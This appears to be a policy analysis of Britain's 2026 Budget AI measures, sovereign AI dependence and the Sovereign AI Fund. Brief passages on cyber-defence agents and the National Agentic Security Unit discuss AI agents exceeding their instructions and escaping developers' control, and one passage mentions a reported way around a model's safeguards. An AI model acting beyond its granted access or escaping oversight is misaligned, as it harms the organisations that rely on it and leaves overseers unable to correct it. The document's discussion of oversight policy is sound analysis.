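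A consultation that ministers promised for 2027 may matter more than some of the spending. It will cover who should be liable for cyber breaches and how to deal with insecure technology at source. When a supplier sells faulty software, the customer often bears most of the cost. If suppliers had to pay more of it, they would have a stronger reason to find the flaws themselves, and they can usually fix a product once for all their customers.

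The National Cyber Shield would use AI agents for defence. The Treasury again gives little detail, but an agent could, for example, help protect patient records. Suppose a doctor's account starts downloading thousands of them at three in the morning from an unfamiliar laptop. The agent could read the hospital's log-in records, check whether the doctor was on duty, look for the same laptop elsewhere on the network and block the account, all within a minute or so, while a human team might not notice for hours.

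The agent might also be wrong: if the doctor was working from home in an emergency, blocking the account could harm a patient. A hospital could require a person to approve every block, but that would slow the defence, and attackers increasingly use AI too. A sensible compromise would let an agent take small, reversible steps alone but require approval before it shuts down anything patients depend on. Stan notes that the Treasury did not say when the tools would come into use or how far they would act without human oversight.

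The programme fits slightly awkwardly with the government's main worry in the autumn of 2026, which was that agents exceed their instructions. An agent that defends a power station needs deep access to the station's systems, and that access would be dangerous if the agent malfunctioned. This risk doesn't justify refusing the technology, because human defenders alone may well be too slow, but it does make the details of the agents' permissions more important than the £60 million.

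Some of the work on those details could take place in a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. This is unrelated to the sealed computing environments in which AISI tests models. The Budget pays only for officials to work out what the sandbox should cover. Another £25 million of the Shield's money is for a challenge fund, under which British companies will compete to develop defences. The security minister gave the reasoning in his CYBERUK speech, arguing that government has secret intelligence that companies cannot match, while companies have the engineers and can build things faster.

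The National Agentic Security Unit, a £40 million measure announced unexpectedly on Budget day, is the spending item closest to Narayan's warning. Its job is to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Unlike AISI, which studies what a model might do, the unit would look for agents already doing it. It could plausibly watch for them on British networks, but it could not detect an agent that had escaped inside an American company's data centre until the company reported the escape or the agent reached a British system. The unit would therefore be much more useful if developers had a legal duty to report incidents.

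The new centre in Manchester, which belongs to the National Cyber Security Centre, will train government specialists in cyber security and AI. It should supply some of the staff these measures need. Trained staff are probably the scarcest resource in the package, since banks and technology companies want the same people and pay them more.

### Research on jobs

Healey promised an approach to AI "that doesn't leave workers behind". Koopman reported that Barclays had just announced plans to cut 5,000 jobs in an efficiency drive involving AI. But the Budget responds to job losses mainly by funding research. The £10 million a year will pay for work on how AI is likely to change jobs and industries and how Britain should prepare, and the AI Economics Institute will study productivity as well as employment.

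The research is probably good value. On Budget day the Treasury cited estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. After ten years, an average hour of work would produce about 4% more than it would have without AI at the low end of that range, and about 14% more at the high end. The government would want very different plans for tax and benefits in those two cases, so even a slightly better forecast could be worth far more than £10 million.

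The figures also don't show who gains. A bank that replaces 5,000 staff with software may become more productive while its former employees become poorer. Researchers could use tax and benefit records to track who finds new work, how long it takes and what it pays. This would show ministers whether, for example, young people entering office jobs need help more urgently than experienced staff who lose them.

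Help for workers and small businesses gets much less attention. The £30 million for local partnerships will support small businesses and give workers AI skills, according to *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026). Britain has roughly 34 million people in work, so this is less than £1 each, even before subtracting the money for businesses. Mayors could still do something useful by concentrating it on a few thousand people in the jobs most exposed to AI. However, it would not be enough to keep Narayan's promise to protect working people if AI displaced workers on a large scale.

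### How industry responded

Technology companies mostly liked the package but had further requests. *Autumn Budget 2026* (Callegari, 2026) collected their responses the next day. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI monitoring company RAIDS AI, welcomed what he called half a billion pounds for safety and security, which is about right if the Budget-day lines are included. He wanted clear guidelines for businesses because they had adopted AI faster than they had learned to govern it, and he recommended audit trails and continuous monitoring. Koopman quoted Tarek Nseir, co-founder of the consultancy Valliance, also asking for clearer guidance.

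Kairinos sells monitoring, so he stands to gain from his advice, but his complaint is reasonable. Most of the security money goes to public bodies. A biosecurity laboratory does little to help a medium-sized company find out whether it may let an agent handle its payroll, and who is liable if the agent pays the wrong people. Clear guidance would be cheap to produce, but officials can't easily write it while ministers are still deciding what the law should be.

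Ritam Gandhi, director of the digital product studio Studio Graphene, praised the support for founders, saying that building a business takes time, capital and a willingness to take risks. Tony Kounnis of the facial recognition company Face Int UK called the lack of money for facial recognition a "glaring oversight", arguing that the technology already helps to tackle crime. He also asked for bolder government plans to build public trust in how companies store and use facial data. Suppliers can be expected to ask for money, but his request for public safeguards is more interesting because a company in a distrusted industry may gain more from credible rules than from a grant.

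The trade body UKAI, which represents more than 270 AI businesses, had a more basic objection. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, called the government's various funds and plans welcome "but nothing joins them together" (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*). He wanted substantial funding for a single national strategy, without which he thought Britain could become a "vassal state" of the countries that control its AI infrastructure. UKAI's members would benefit from such funding, and a strategy would not by itself produce any chips. But a Google Cloud outage had just shown the danger by disrupting British banks, businesses and courts, and nothing in the package would have kept them running.

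## Why Britain depends on foreign AI

The government's own science advisers, the Council for Science and Technology, had already raised a concern similar to Flagg's fear of a "vassal state". In July 2026 they wrote to Narayan that without "deliberate and urgent action", Britain risked becoming "a high-value AI customer" rather than a country that could shape the technology. The letter became public only on 19 October, five days before the "let rip" story appeared.

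### What the council recommended

The Council for Science and Technology gives the prime minister independent advice on science and technology policy, which ministers are free to ignore. Academics, business people and investors attended its June 2025 meeting, including the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt and the venture capitalist Saul Klein, according to the minutes (Council for Science and Technology, 2025). Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired the meeting.

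The council wanted a national plan for AI sovereignty, according to Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*. It made four recommendations:

1. Map the AI infrastructure that Britain has and relies on.
2. Appoint a single official to coordinate decisions on AI investment.
3. Strengthen skills, research and access to data.
4. Test British AI models in public services, including health care and national security, while keeping access to the best foreign systems.

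The council suggested setting aside time on national supercomputers for the trials. It also asked ministers to consider an open-source British model proposed by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

Mapping and coordination would cost very little, and it is slightly alarming that advisers had to ask for them. Unluckily, the council asked for one official to take charge in the same month that Burnham abolished DSIT, the obvious department for that official.

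*Sovereign AI* usually means AI capability that a country controls enough to keep using if foreign suppliers or governments withdraw access. The council uses a broader definition, which EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026) summarises as having enough influence over AI to meet national goals, gain economic and public value, and stay resilient under pressure. A country could achieve one of these aims without the others.

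The risk in buying AI from abroad depends on how badly Britain would suffer if a supplier stopped selling or raised its prices, and how quickly it could switch to another. Both differ considerably between chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications. Being a customer is not a problem in itself. Britain buys most of its phones abroad without being seen as subservient to their makers. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 listed "becoming a great customer" among its principles, alongside its better-known aim of making Britain "an AI maker, not an AI taker".

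### Chips, data centres and cloud services

Most advanced AI runs on chips designed by the American company Nvidia and made in Taiwan. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes an Oxford study that found AI data centres in only 33 countries, nearly all of them reliant on a single chip maker. The main alternatives to Nvidia are also American, and switching to them is slow because developers have spent years writing software for Nvidia's products.

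If chip deliveries stopped, the chips already in Britain would keep working, but the country would fall behind over a few years as its machines aged and other countries bought better ones. A price rise would do damage sooner, since everyone who rents computing power would end up paying part of it. Britain could do little about either. Many other countries also depend on imported chips, and even the United States cannot yet make all the chips it needs at home.

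A data centre located in Britain is not necessarily under British control. According to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026), Oxford researchers told Parliament in the summer of 2026 that Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of only about 0.1%.

The researchers attributed the gap to the *control plane*, the software through which a cloud company runs its machines. It controls which customers can log in and which servers do which jobs. If an American owner, or its government, used it to cut off British customers, servers in a British data centre "could become unusable". British officials could seize the machines, but they might then need weeks or months to make them useful.

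Most organisations rent storage and computing from a cloud company, usually Amazon, Microsoft or Google. These three had almost two-thirds of the world market in 2025, according to a House of Lords Library briefing (2026), and the only non-American companies in the top eight were Chinese. UKTN's opinion article *The UK's AI future depends on more than compute* (2026) gives an estimate of £8 billion for the British public sector's contracts with large American technology companies.

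Britain would probably suffer most from a sudden loss of cloud services, because they hold records and run payments and email as well as AI. They are also hard to leave. A department that has used one provider for ten years may have a long contract, data in that provider's own formats and staff who know no other system. MPs on the science committee called this "vendor lock-in" and thought the government "worryingly comfortable" with it. Lock-in also lets the provider raise prices by up to roughly the cost of moving.

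The one well-known cut-off was small. In 2025 Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court itself. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free speech online, treats such cases as proof that Washington could shut down a government's computers. Matthias Bauer of the European Centre for International Political Economy is "highly sceptical" that it would.

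Bauer is probably right about a total shutdown, because American companies would lose a large market and every other customer would have a reason to leave. Khan's case is better evidence for the narrower claim that the United States can use these companies against particular people and institutions.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can also require an American company to hand over data it holds in another country. Microsoft's legal director in France told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee this would never happen to French citizens' data without French consent. In March 2026, when the minister Ian Murray was asked about British government data, he said his department had made no central assessment of the Act's implications. The council's proposed map would at least show ministers how much was at stake.

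### Frontier models and the applications built on them

Britain has no frontier model of its own, and in June 2026 a US order showed how quickly it could lose access to foreign ones. On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order covered even foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic said it therefore had to switch the models off for everyone.

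Officials had told Anthropic that they acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and also worked on rival models, which the government had not restricted. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the controls had been lifted and that it would begin restoring access the next day. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced the notice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced similar restrictions.

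This loss of access was relatively mild. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most British users went back to the previous generation for about 19 days. American customers lost the new models too, which presumably gave the US government a reason to settle the matter quickly. An order aimed at Britain alone, or at every model, would have been much worse. The speed was still alarming, because a hospital or bank that relied on Fable 5 had no time to prepare.

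Replacing one model with another is fairly easy. A programmer can often redirect requests to a different company in a day, though a careful user would then spend weeks checking that the new model gave reliable answers. Being able to switch protects customers against a price rise by one developer but, as with the biosecurity laboratory's suppliers, not against action by the US government.

Applications are the products that people use, such as a program that drafts a doctor's notes. Britain has more of its own companies in this area, but few large ones. Of the 50 promising private AI companies that *Forbes* chose in April 2026, 44 were based in the United States and one, the video-avatar maker Synthesia, was British. The list leaves out many Chinese companies because of how they are owned. The British public sector also relies heavily on the American data-analysis company Palantir. The science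 committee was more concerned about Palantir than about any other supplier, and thought it "far from the only company capable" of the work.

If one application disappeared, its users would struggle for a few months while they found another, but the damage would rarely spread further. However, many applications send each request to a foreign model on a foreign cloud, so a British-branded product can stop working as soon as the model does.

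### Electricity and the grid

High electricity prices help explain why Britain has so little computing capacity. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, estimated that powering a 100-megawatt data centre for a year would cost £226.5 million in Britain, compared with £156.3 million in France, £67 million in Sweden and £56.8 million in the United States, according to Computer Weekly.

Choosing Britain over the United States would therefore cost an extra £170 million a year. Electricity is only part of the bill, though, because AI chips are so expensive. If the building and its chips cost £3 billion and last five years, they cost £600 million a year, and British power would raise the total annual cost by about a quarter. A company that needed to be near British customers, or to keep data in the country, might accept that, but a company training a large model could do it in Sweden.

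Delay may be a bigger obstacle than price. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) cite the government's admission that some data centre projects face a 15-year wait for a grid connection. Nvidia has recently released a new generation of chips every year or two, so nobody can sensibly plan an AI data centre that far ahead. They also report that London has 80% of Britain's working data centre capacity, while the north-east is still waiting for thousands of promised jobs.

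Proposals for speeding up construction concentrate on planning. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* recommends that ministers take over decisions on the largest projects, that councils keep some of the business rates from data centres, and that government publish a list of suitable public land. Sharing the rates with councils seems particularly sensible, since local people otherwise get the noise and construction traffic while the tax goes elsewhere. The institute also wants AI Growth Zones, where the government tries to speed up construction, to produce new projects rather than just relabel those that would have gone ahead anyway.

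These reforms would bring more computing to Britain, but not necessarily more control. In September 2025 Microsoft announced $30 billion (£22 billion) for AI infrastructure and its British operations, and Google's parent company announced a £5 billion investment. If they build everything they promised, Britain's 4% share could rise without any change in its 0.1% share. Cheaper power would also help British owners, but they would still need billions to buy chips.

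### Three harms that are easy to confuse

Advocates of sovereign AI tend to conflate three concerns: that Britain could lose access to AI in a dispute, that profits and skills flow abroad, and that Britain lacks influence over how models behave. People who worry about one of these often propose a British AI company as the answer to all three.

Disputes that might threaten Britain's access to foreign AI already exist. In April 2026 Trump reportedly threatened Britain with a "big tariff" over its tax on digital services. A British AI company would help only if it controlled its own computing. If it ran its model on servers rented from Amazon in London, an American order to Amazon could take the model offline. A hospital running a downloaded Chinese model on its own machines would carry on as before. Access therefore depends much less on the developer's nationality than on who holds the weights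 and the hardware. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), at Cambridge University, writes that a government "has rented access" when it depends on a single vendor's terms of service.

A British company would do the most to keep profits and skills in the country, provided it stayed British. In November 2025 the House of Lords science committee warned of an "incubator economy", in which companies start in Britain and then move abroad to grow. It noted that Britain had four of the world's top ten universities but only three of the top 100 companies by research spending. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, many of the researchers and their salaries stayed in London, but the profits now belong to an American company's shareholders.

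Even a company that stays in Britain keeps only part of what its customers pay. If a British firm charges a hospital £100 for an AI service and spends £40 on an American model, that £40 leaves the country, and some of the rest probably goes on American cloud services. The firm would still employ people and pay tax in Britain, so it would be worth having, but the total sales of British AI companies would overstate what the country earns.

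The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* presented national champions as a way to give Britain some say over the values and safety of future AI. Britain could regulate a champion more easily than a company in California, but that would not change the American and Chinese models that most people use, or stop a foreign developer's agent from breaking into a British computer. There is also no reason to assume that a British company competing with larger rivals would be more careful than they are.

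AISI has arguably given Britain more influence than a middling British model would. Cavanaugh and Singer write that it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Sovereign AI could therefore plausibly protect access and keep some wealth at home. But it is a weak way to deal with Narayan's main worry in October, which was systems that their developers cannot control.

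### The case for buying abroad

The simplest objection is that Britain can't afford to compete. By April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had raised $242.6 billion (about £180 billion) between them. Narayan told Parliament that the government was putting £1.6 billion into sovereign AI, less than 1% of that total. Even the £20 billion that technology bosses requested in September (Koopman, 2026, *'Resilience or reliance'*) would be about a ninth of it.

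The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* calls full self-sufficiency too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, "simply impossible". The institute has received a lot of money from Larry Ellison, co-founder of the American cloud company Oracle, but analysts without that connection agree. Dario Maisto of the research company Forrester told Computer Weekly that a mid-sized country could not realistically build its own cloud and AI capabilities, because the largest companies had a head start of many years.

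Buying the best models also gives British users better AI day to day. The June order deprived them of the newest models for about 5% of the year. If they had used a weaker British model to avoid that risk, they would have had worse AI for the other 95% as well. A sovereign model makes more sense as a backup, kept in working order in case access is cut off again.

Open-weight models may already provide one, since nobody can withdraw them once released and recent ones trail closed models by only a few months on cyber tasks. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body Open UK, argues that governments should open technology up "instead of policing where it's from". She points out that 96% of commercial software depends to some extent on open-source code, which people all over the world write.

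Open weights offer only limited insurance. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, and their developers could stop publishing new versions at any time. Running the models also takes computing power, so the 0.1% still matters. A country that can't run a downloaded model at scale is not much safer than one that doesn't have the model.

The Trump administration also argues that other countries should buy AI from abroad. It says "real AI sovereignty" means "owning and using best in class technology", according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In practice, that means American technology. CNAS (2026) doubts that foreign buyers will accept this argument. After June they had a good reason not to, because the administration had stopped them from using the best American technology.

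Some people hope Britain can overcome the problem of scale by working with other countries. The Oxford researchers want it to develop advanced AI with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, in a consortium modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) suggests backing open-source developers in Britain, Europe and the Commonwealth. Pooling money would help, but joint projects can take decades to catch up with their rivals. Airbus, founded in 1970, did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. Governments that share a project also argue about which country gets the jobs.

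### Which dependence to accept

The council took a middle position, asking the government to work out "where national capability matters, where dependence is acceptable" and where Britain could credibly lead. This is more useful than a general call for sovereignty because ministers would have to choose, but the published accounts of the letter do not show how the council would do so.

One reasonable way to decide where Britain needs its own AI is to ask what would happen in the first week without a service. If a council lost the AI that drafts its letters, staff would write them by hand and residents would wait a little longer, so paying extra for a British version would be a waste. If the ambulance service came to rely on AI to decide where to send crews, people could die during a week without it, so it would need a tested fallback on hardware that Britain controls. The Oxford researchers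 recommend something similar, sovereign control of the computing behind critical national functions, which is a far smaller job than replacing Amazon.

By this method, Britain's dependence on Nvidia for chips is unavoidable for the next few years rather than acceptable. The best Britain can do is keep enough hardware in the country to get through an interruption.

Narayan's own approach puts more weight on bargaining. In February 2026 he defined AI sovereignty as having enough "strategic leverage" to be sure of continued access, and set out three steps: secure enough of the critical inputs, buy from more suppliers and eventually "build British". A country has leverage if its suppliers would lose something they value by cutting it off. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* similarly warns that without leverage Britain could neither capture AI's economic value nor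 keep its citizens safe.

The science committee was less convinced. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, said in July that leverage "may not be sufficient" and that Britain risked losing access "at the whim of its partners", according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. Events have so far supported her. AISI was probably Britain's best source of leverage, but it did not prevent the order in June or the White House's request in September. Leverage may have helped to shorten both interruptions, but a service that needs AI every hour cannot wait for negotiations.

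According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government has also resisted publishing a list of the capabilities it wants Britain to control, citing national security. That concern has some merit, because enemies could use a list of what Britain cannot do without. But a company deciding whether to build a British product needs some idea of what the government will want to buy. Ministers could name the broad functions that must keep working if Britain loses access to foreign AI, such as emergency care and payments, and keep details of specific systems secret.

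## How the government backs British AI companies and chips

Ministers have not published such a list, but they are already spending money on British AI. They buy shares in young companies, give them time on public supercomputers and have promised to buy new kinds of chip. The sums are tiny compared with what the big American developers raise, which is a much more serious problem for some aims than for others.

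### How the Sovereign AI Fund invests

The fund opened on 16 April 2026 with £500 million of taxpayers' money. It works like a venture capital fund, which buys small stakes in many young companies and expects a few big successes to pay for the failures. Its chair, the venture capitalist James Wise, expected to invest directly in 40 to 50 companies, according to the start-up news site 150sec.

An investment goes roughly like this:

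1. The fund finds a company in one of six fields. Sovereign AI, the government unit that runs the fund, lists these as computing infrastructure, new kinds of AI model, health, scientific discovery, safety and testing, and industrial AI.
2. It agrees to invest alongside private investors on market terms, usually putting in between £1 million and £10 million.
3. An independent committee approves the deal. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), Narayan said the committee would take the "vast majority" of decisions. Exceptional cases may go to the board of British Technology Investments, the government-owned company through which the fund invests.
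4. If somebody later buys the company, or it lists on a stock exchange, taxpayers get their share of the price.

The fund also offers things that a private investor cannot. It promises visa decisions within one working day and ten free visas for each company it invests in, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. It will pay the legal fees of a start-up that wants to restructure as a British company, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Sovereign AI Fund*.

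Some companies receive computing time instead of cash. In return, several have given the fund a right of first refusal, meaning they must offer it the chance to invest when they next raise money. Mishcon de Reya counted five such deals. This seems a good bargain for the public, because the state loses only computing time if a company fails and can buy shares if it does well, though they will probably cost more by then.

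It is less clear how much money the fund has for buying shares. The launch announcement mentions a £282 million offer for research and development, which pays for resources such as shared datasets, but doesn't make clear whether this comes out of the £500 million. If it does, £218 million is left for shares, enough for about 40 companies at £5 million each.

### What it has bought

By late November 2026 the government had announced stakes in at least eight companies. The first was Callosum, whose software lets different types of chip work together. In May, Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) reported stakes in two better-known companies. One is Ineffable Intelligence, the new company of David Silver, who used to lead research on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at Google DeepMind. The other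 is Isomorphic Labs, which designs medicines.

The other five came in the second half of the year:

- **August:** a chip start-up, announced in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026).
- **October:** Augur, a security company, which also gets supercomputer time, according to Tech.eu's *The UK government's £500M VC fund invests in UK security startup Augur* (2026).
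- **5 November:** Potential Sciences, which wants to use AI to design medicines and is the subject of the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026).
- **11 November:** Fractile, which designs chips for inference, the work of running a model once it has been trained.
- **23 November:** Agon, which is building a simulated battlefield for testing military AI.

These investments are all less than eight months old, so it is too early to judge whether they were good ones. Narayan said in a written answer that the government will look at whether the fund helps important AI companies grow and stay in Britain, and whether it attracts private money, but he gave no target for either.

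The fund does not comment on how much it invests in each company, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*. This matters most for Fractile, which raised over £500 million at a valuation of over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). A normal £10 million investment would buy about 0.2% of Fractile and almost no influence. But Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile* cites a Telegraph report that the fund was investing hundreds of millions. A £200 million investment would buy about 4% and use around a third of the fund's money. Private funds often keep such figures secret, but Parliament has a reasonable claim to know how much this fund invested in Fractile.

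Accounts also differ on how much the Budget added to the fund. HM Treasury announced an extra £60 million on 24 October, partly to take the fund into "physical and industrial" AI, meaning robots and models built into factories, energy and logistics. A month later the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) put the Budget's addition at £140 million. In early December the fund's website gave its size as "£600M+", which fits only the larger figure. The other £80 million may be from another line of the Budget package.

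### Public supercomputers for start-ups

The AI Research Resource is a group of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Researchers use it, and since April the fund has also been giving start-ups time on it. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* explains that, to qualify, a company must do substantial AI research in Britain. Assessors then consider how much its work matters to the country, how it could grow, how good the research is and whether the company needs the computing power.

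A successful company gets up to a million GPU hours for free. GPUs are the chips that do most AI work, and a million GPU hours is equivalent to about 114 of them running nonstop for a year.

Six companies received the first allocations. Prima Mente works on brain diseases and Twig Bio on industrial biology, while Cursive and Odyssey are developing new kinds of general AI system. The other two directly address Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers. Cosine makes coding agents that run entirely on a customer's own machines, and Doubleword helps organisations run models without a foreign cloud.

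Demand for computing time is far greater than supply. In the first three months the fund received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, so it could supply only about 48 million hours in a year, even if it ran nonstop and nobody else used it. The government doubled the amount available to start-ups in June and has since closed the round to new applicants.

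### The AI Hardware Plan

On 8 June 2026, six weeks before Burnham abolished DSIT, the department's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) set out £1.1 billion of support for British chips and related technology. The plan has five main parts.

| Part | £ million | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| National supercomputer | 750 | Due by 2030; includes £400m for specialised chips |
| Hardware investment fund | up to 150 | Money from the state-owned British Business Bank; the American firm Playground Global runs the fund |
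| Innovation | 120 | Help with prototypes, and at least £20m for a laboratory that tests new chips on real tasks |
| Skills | 80 | Bursaries, doctoral training and work with schools |
| Hardware security research | 18 | Chips that are harder to hack |

Two-thirds of the money is for one computer, due by 2030. Koopman (2026), in *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race*, reported that ministers expect it to be among the world's most advanced when it arrives. That is hard to predict, because Nvidia will probably have released at least two more generations of chips by then. The computer's design should help it keep up a little, since it will combine several types of chip and can add new ones over time.

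Customers want to see a new company's chip working in a large system before they buy it, but the company can't afford to build that system without customers. The government's plan addresses this with an *advance market commitment*, a promise to buy a product that meets certain requirements, made before the product exists. The company can show the promise to investors, raise money and finish the chip, and the government pays if it works. Donors have used the same method to get vaccines made for poor countries.

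DSIT put £150 million into this commitment, up from the £100 million ministers had announced earlier, and planned to award it in the summer of 2026. Another £250 million of purchases would follow. The public loses little if the chips fail, as long as officials are willing to reject a disappointing chip from a British company that ministers have praised. DSIT does not reserve the combined £400 million for British firms, so some of it could go abroad.

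The government's funding for skills looks small compared with the shortage of chip workers. DSIT expects the industry to be 10,400 workers short by 2030. It plans to provide 1,200 undergraduate bursaries over three academic years and extra funding for 500 doctoral students. If all of these students joined the industry, they would fill about a sixth of the gap.

### The government as a customer

Public contracts could help British companies more than grants do, because a company with a regular customer doesn't need rescuing. On 31 August the UK government opened a competition worth up to £100 million for start-ups that can solve problems set by public bodies. The first four problems are how to make the NHS more productive, put AI into military equipment, use computing power more efficiently, and help security chiefs judge whether a particular AI agent is safe to use. The last is probably the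 part of Britain's industrial policy closest to Narayan's warning. Companies keep the rights to what they develop, so they can sell it elsewhere.

Ordinary government purchasing is much bigger and has changed much less. A peer told the House of Lords on 1 June that Narayan had admitted it was too hard for British start-ups to win public contracts. The minister who answered said the government's cloud purchasing scheme does not choose or exclude suppliers purely by nationality, according to the exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). That rule is sensible for getting value for money, but it means that Britain has set aside £100 million for its own start-ups while the public sector holds, by one estimate, £8 billion of contracts with large American technology companies.

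### The proposed British model

The Alan Turing Institute proposed an open-source model, and the Council for Science and Technology asked ministers to consider it. In autumn 2026 it was still a proposal, and none of the AI spending items published in the Budget pays for it.

In the fuller sense, an open-source model is an open-weight model whose developer also publishes the training code and enough about the data for others to check how the model was built. To make one, a team would have to gather text it was allowed to use, train the model for weeks on a supercomputer, adjust it to follow instructions, test it and publish it. The team would have to repeat most of this every year or two to keep the model from becoming badly outdated.

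Peers raised the idea of a British model in the June debate, a month before the council wrote its letter. One named seven countries investing in their own models, including France, South Korea and Ukraine. The minister said the fund would concentrate on areas where Britain could "realistically develop a comparative advantage". Asked about building an open-source model with allies, she said she could not give a definitive government view.

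Switzerland, another of the seven, shows that it can be done. In 2025 its public universities released a model called Apertus, which they trained on a national supercomputer in roughly 6 million GPU hours. Isambard-AI uses the same type of chip and could supply that many in about seven weeks if it did nothing else. Apertus was far behind the best American models, though, and a British equivalent probably would be too.

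Better open-weight models already exist, so a British one would need another justification. Public bodies might trust it more if they knew what was in its training data. Building it would also give Britain a team that knew how to train a large model and didn't work for an American company, and that team might be worth more than the model.

### Is it enough money?

In September technology executives asked Burnham for £20 billion to support British AI. The extra £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund is 0.3% of that, and even £140 million would be 0.7%.

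American companies operate on a much larger scale. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale in November raised about $81 billion (roughly £60 billion). That is about a hundred times the size of the fund and three times what the executives wanted.

The fund's million GPU hours per start-up would not get anyone near building a British rival to the best American models. Meta used about 31 million GPU hours to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024, and a company has to train a new model every few months to stay at the frontier. Coming second is also a poor business, because customers can switch to a better general-purpose model within days. If the government put the whole fund into one British frontier model, it would probably get a mediocre model that was soon out of date.

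The comparison matters much less for companies that don't have to buy computing power on that scale:

- **Chip design.** A design company's main costs are engineers, software and test chips, and it can pay someone else's factory to make the product. This is still expensive, as Fractile's £500 million round shows, but it is within reach of a British company with private investors.
- **Testing tools.** These need skilled people far more than huge computers. AISI's free testing software is already in use around the world, and AISI built it with a tiny fraction of a frontier developer's budget.
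- **Specialised models.** Good data can matter more than size. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of its creators a Nobel Prize, on the equivalent of 100 to 200 GPUs over a few weeks. A million GPU hours would have covered that final training several times over.

Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) says that the fund will not try to outspend larger economies and wants a "sovereign edge" in a few fields. Wise has answered critics of its small investments by saying that they can change a company's course, according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026). A small investment could plausibly do that for a company with ten employees.

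A peer made a better criticism in the June debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, saying that the biggest challenge went beyond initial funding because Britain was losing companies to foreign investors once they needed to grow. British AI start-ups raised almost $8 billion in 2025, by Narayan's figures, but they tend to struggle later, when they need hundreds of millions to grow. A fund that usually invests no more than £10 million can do little to help with that. The British Business Bank can invest more, which may be why it joined the Fractile funding round.

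### How these policies fail

The most familiar failure is that a British company succeeds and then a foreign one buys it. Narayan gave a similar example in February in *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum* (Narayan, 2026). He praised the Labour government of 1978 for putting £50 million into Inmos, a chip company in Bristol and Newport, and blamed Margaret Thatcher for selling it too early. He pointed out that today's Welsh chip industry grew from Inmos's factory in Wales, and that some Inmos staff went on to the company that created Arm. The public may therefore have got a decent return on Inmos, but it would never have appeared in an investment fund's accounts.

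Arm is a weaker example than he suggested. It designs technology found in most of the world's phones and is still based in Cambridge, but Japan's SoftBank bought it in 2016 and later listed it in New York. The engineers stayed in Britain, while most of the profits went abroad. Isomorphic Labs, one of the fund's companies, was never independent, because Google's parent company set it up.

When asked in the Lords how it would keep growing companies in Britain, the government said it wanted to make the country the best place "to start, to scale and to stay", and pointed to public compute, purchasing and new data centres. These give companies reasons to stay but don't prevent a sale, and a small shareholder can rarely stop one. A 2021 law lets ministers block a foreign takeover, but only on national security grounds. A modest safeguard would be to make companies that move abroad repay the value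 of their free computing time.

The government may also back the wrong companies. The law firm Travers Smith points out that the Sovereign AI Fund takes a different kind of risk from the British Business Bank, because it picks companies itself while the bank typically invests in other funds that choose them. Graphcore, another Bristol chip designer, was worth $2.8 billion in 2020 and looked like a British rival to Nvidia. It never won enough customers, and SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million. Some failures are normal in venture capital, but ministers have to defend each one in Parliament, which could tempt them to keep a failing company alive.

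To guard against this, the government relies on the independent committee and on private investors who risk their own money alongside it. That should screen out the worst ideas, but a company that private investors already want may not need public money. Fractile's other backers include CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent, and the American firms Lightspeed and Redpoint. They might well have completed the round without the British government. The fund can probably make more difference to an unfashionable company, but it is also more likely to lose its money there.

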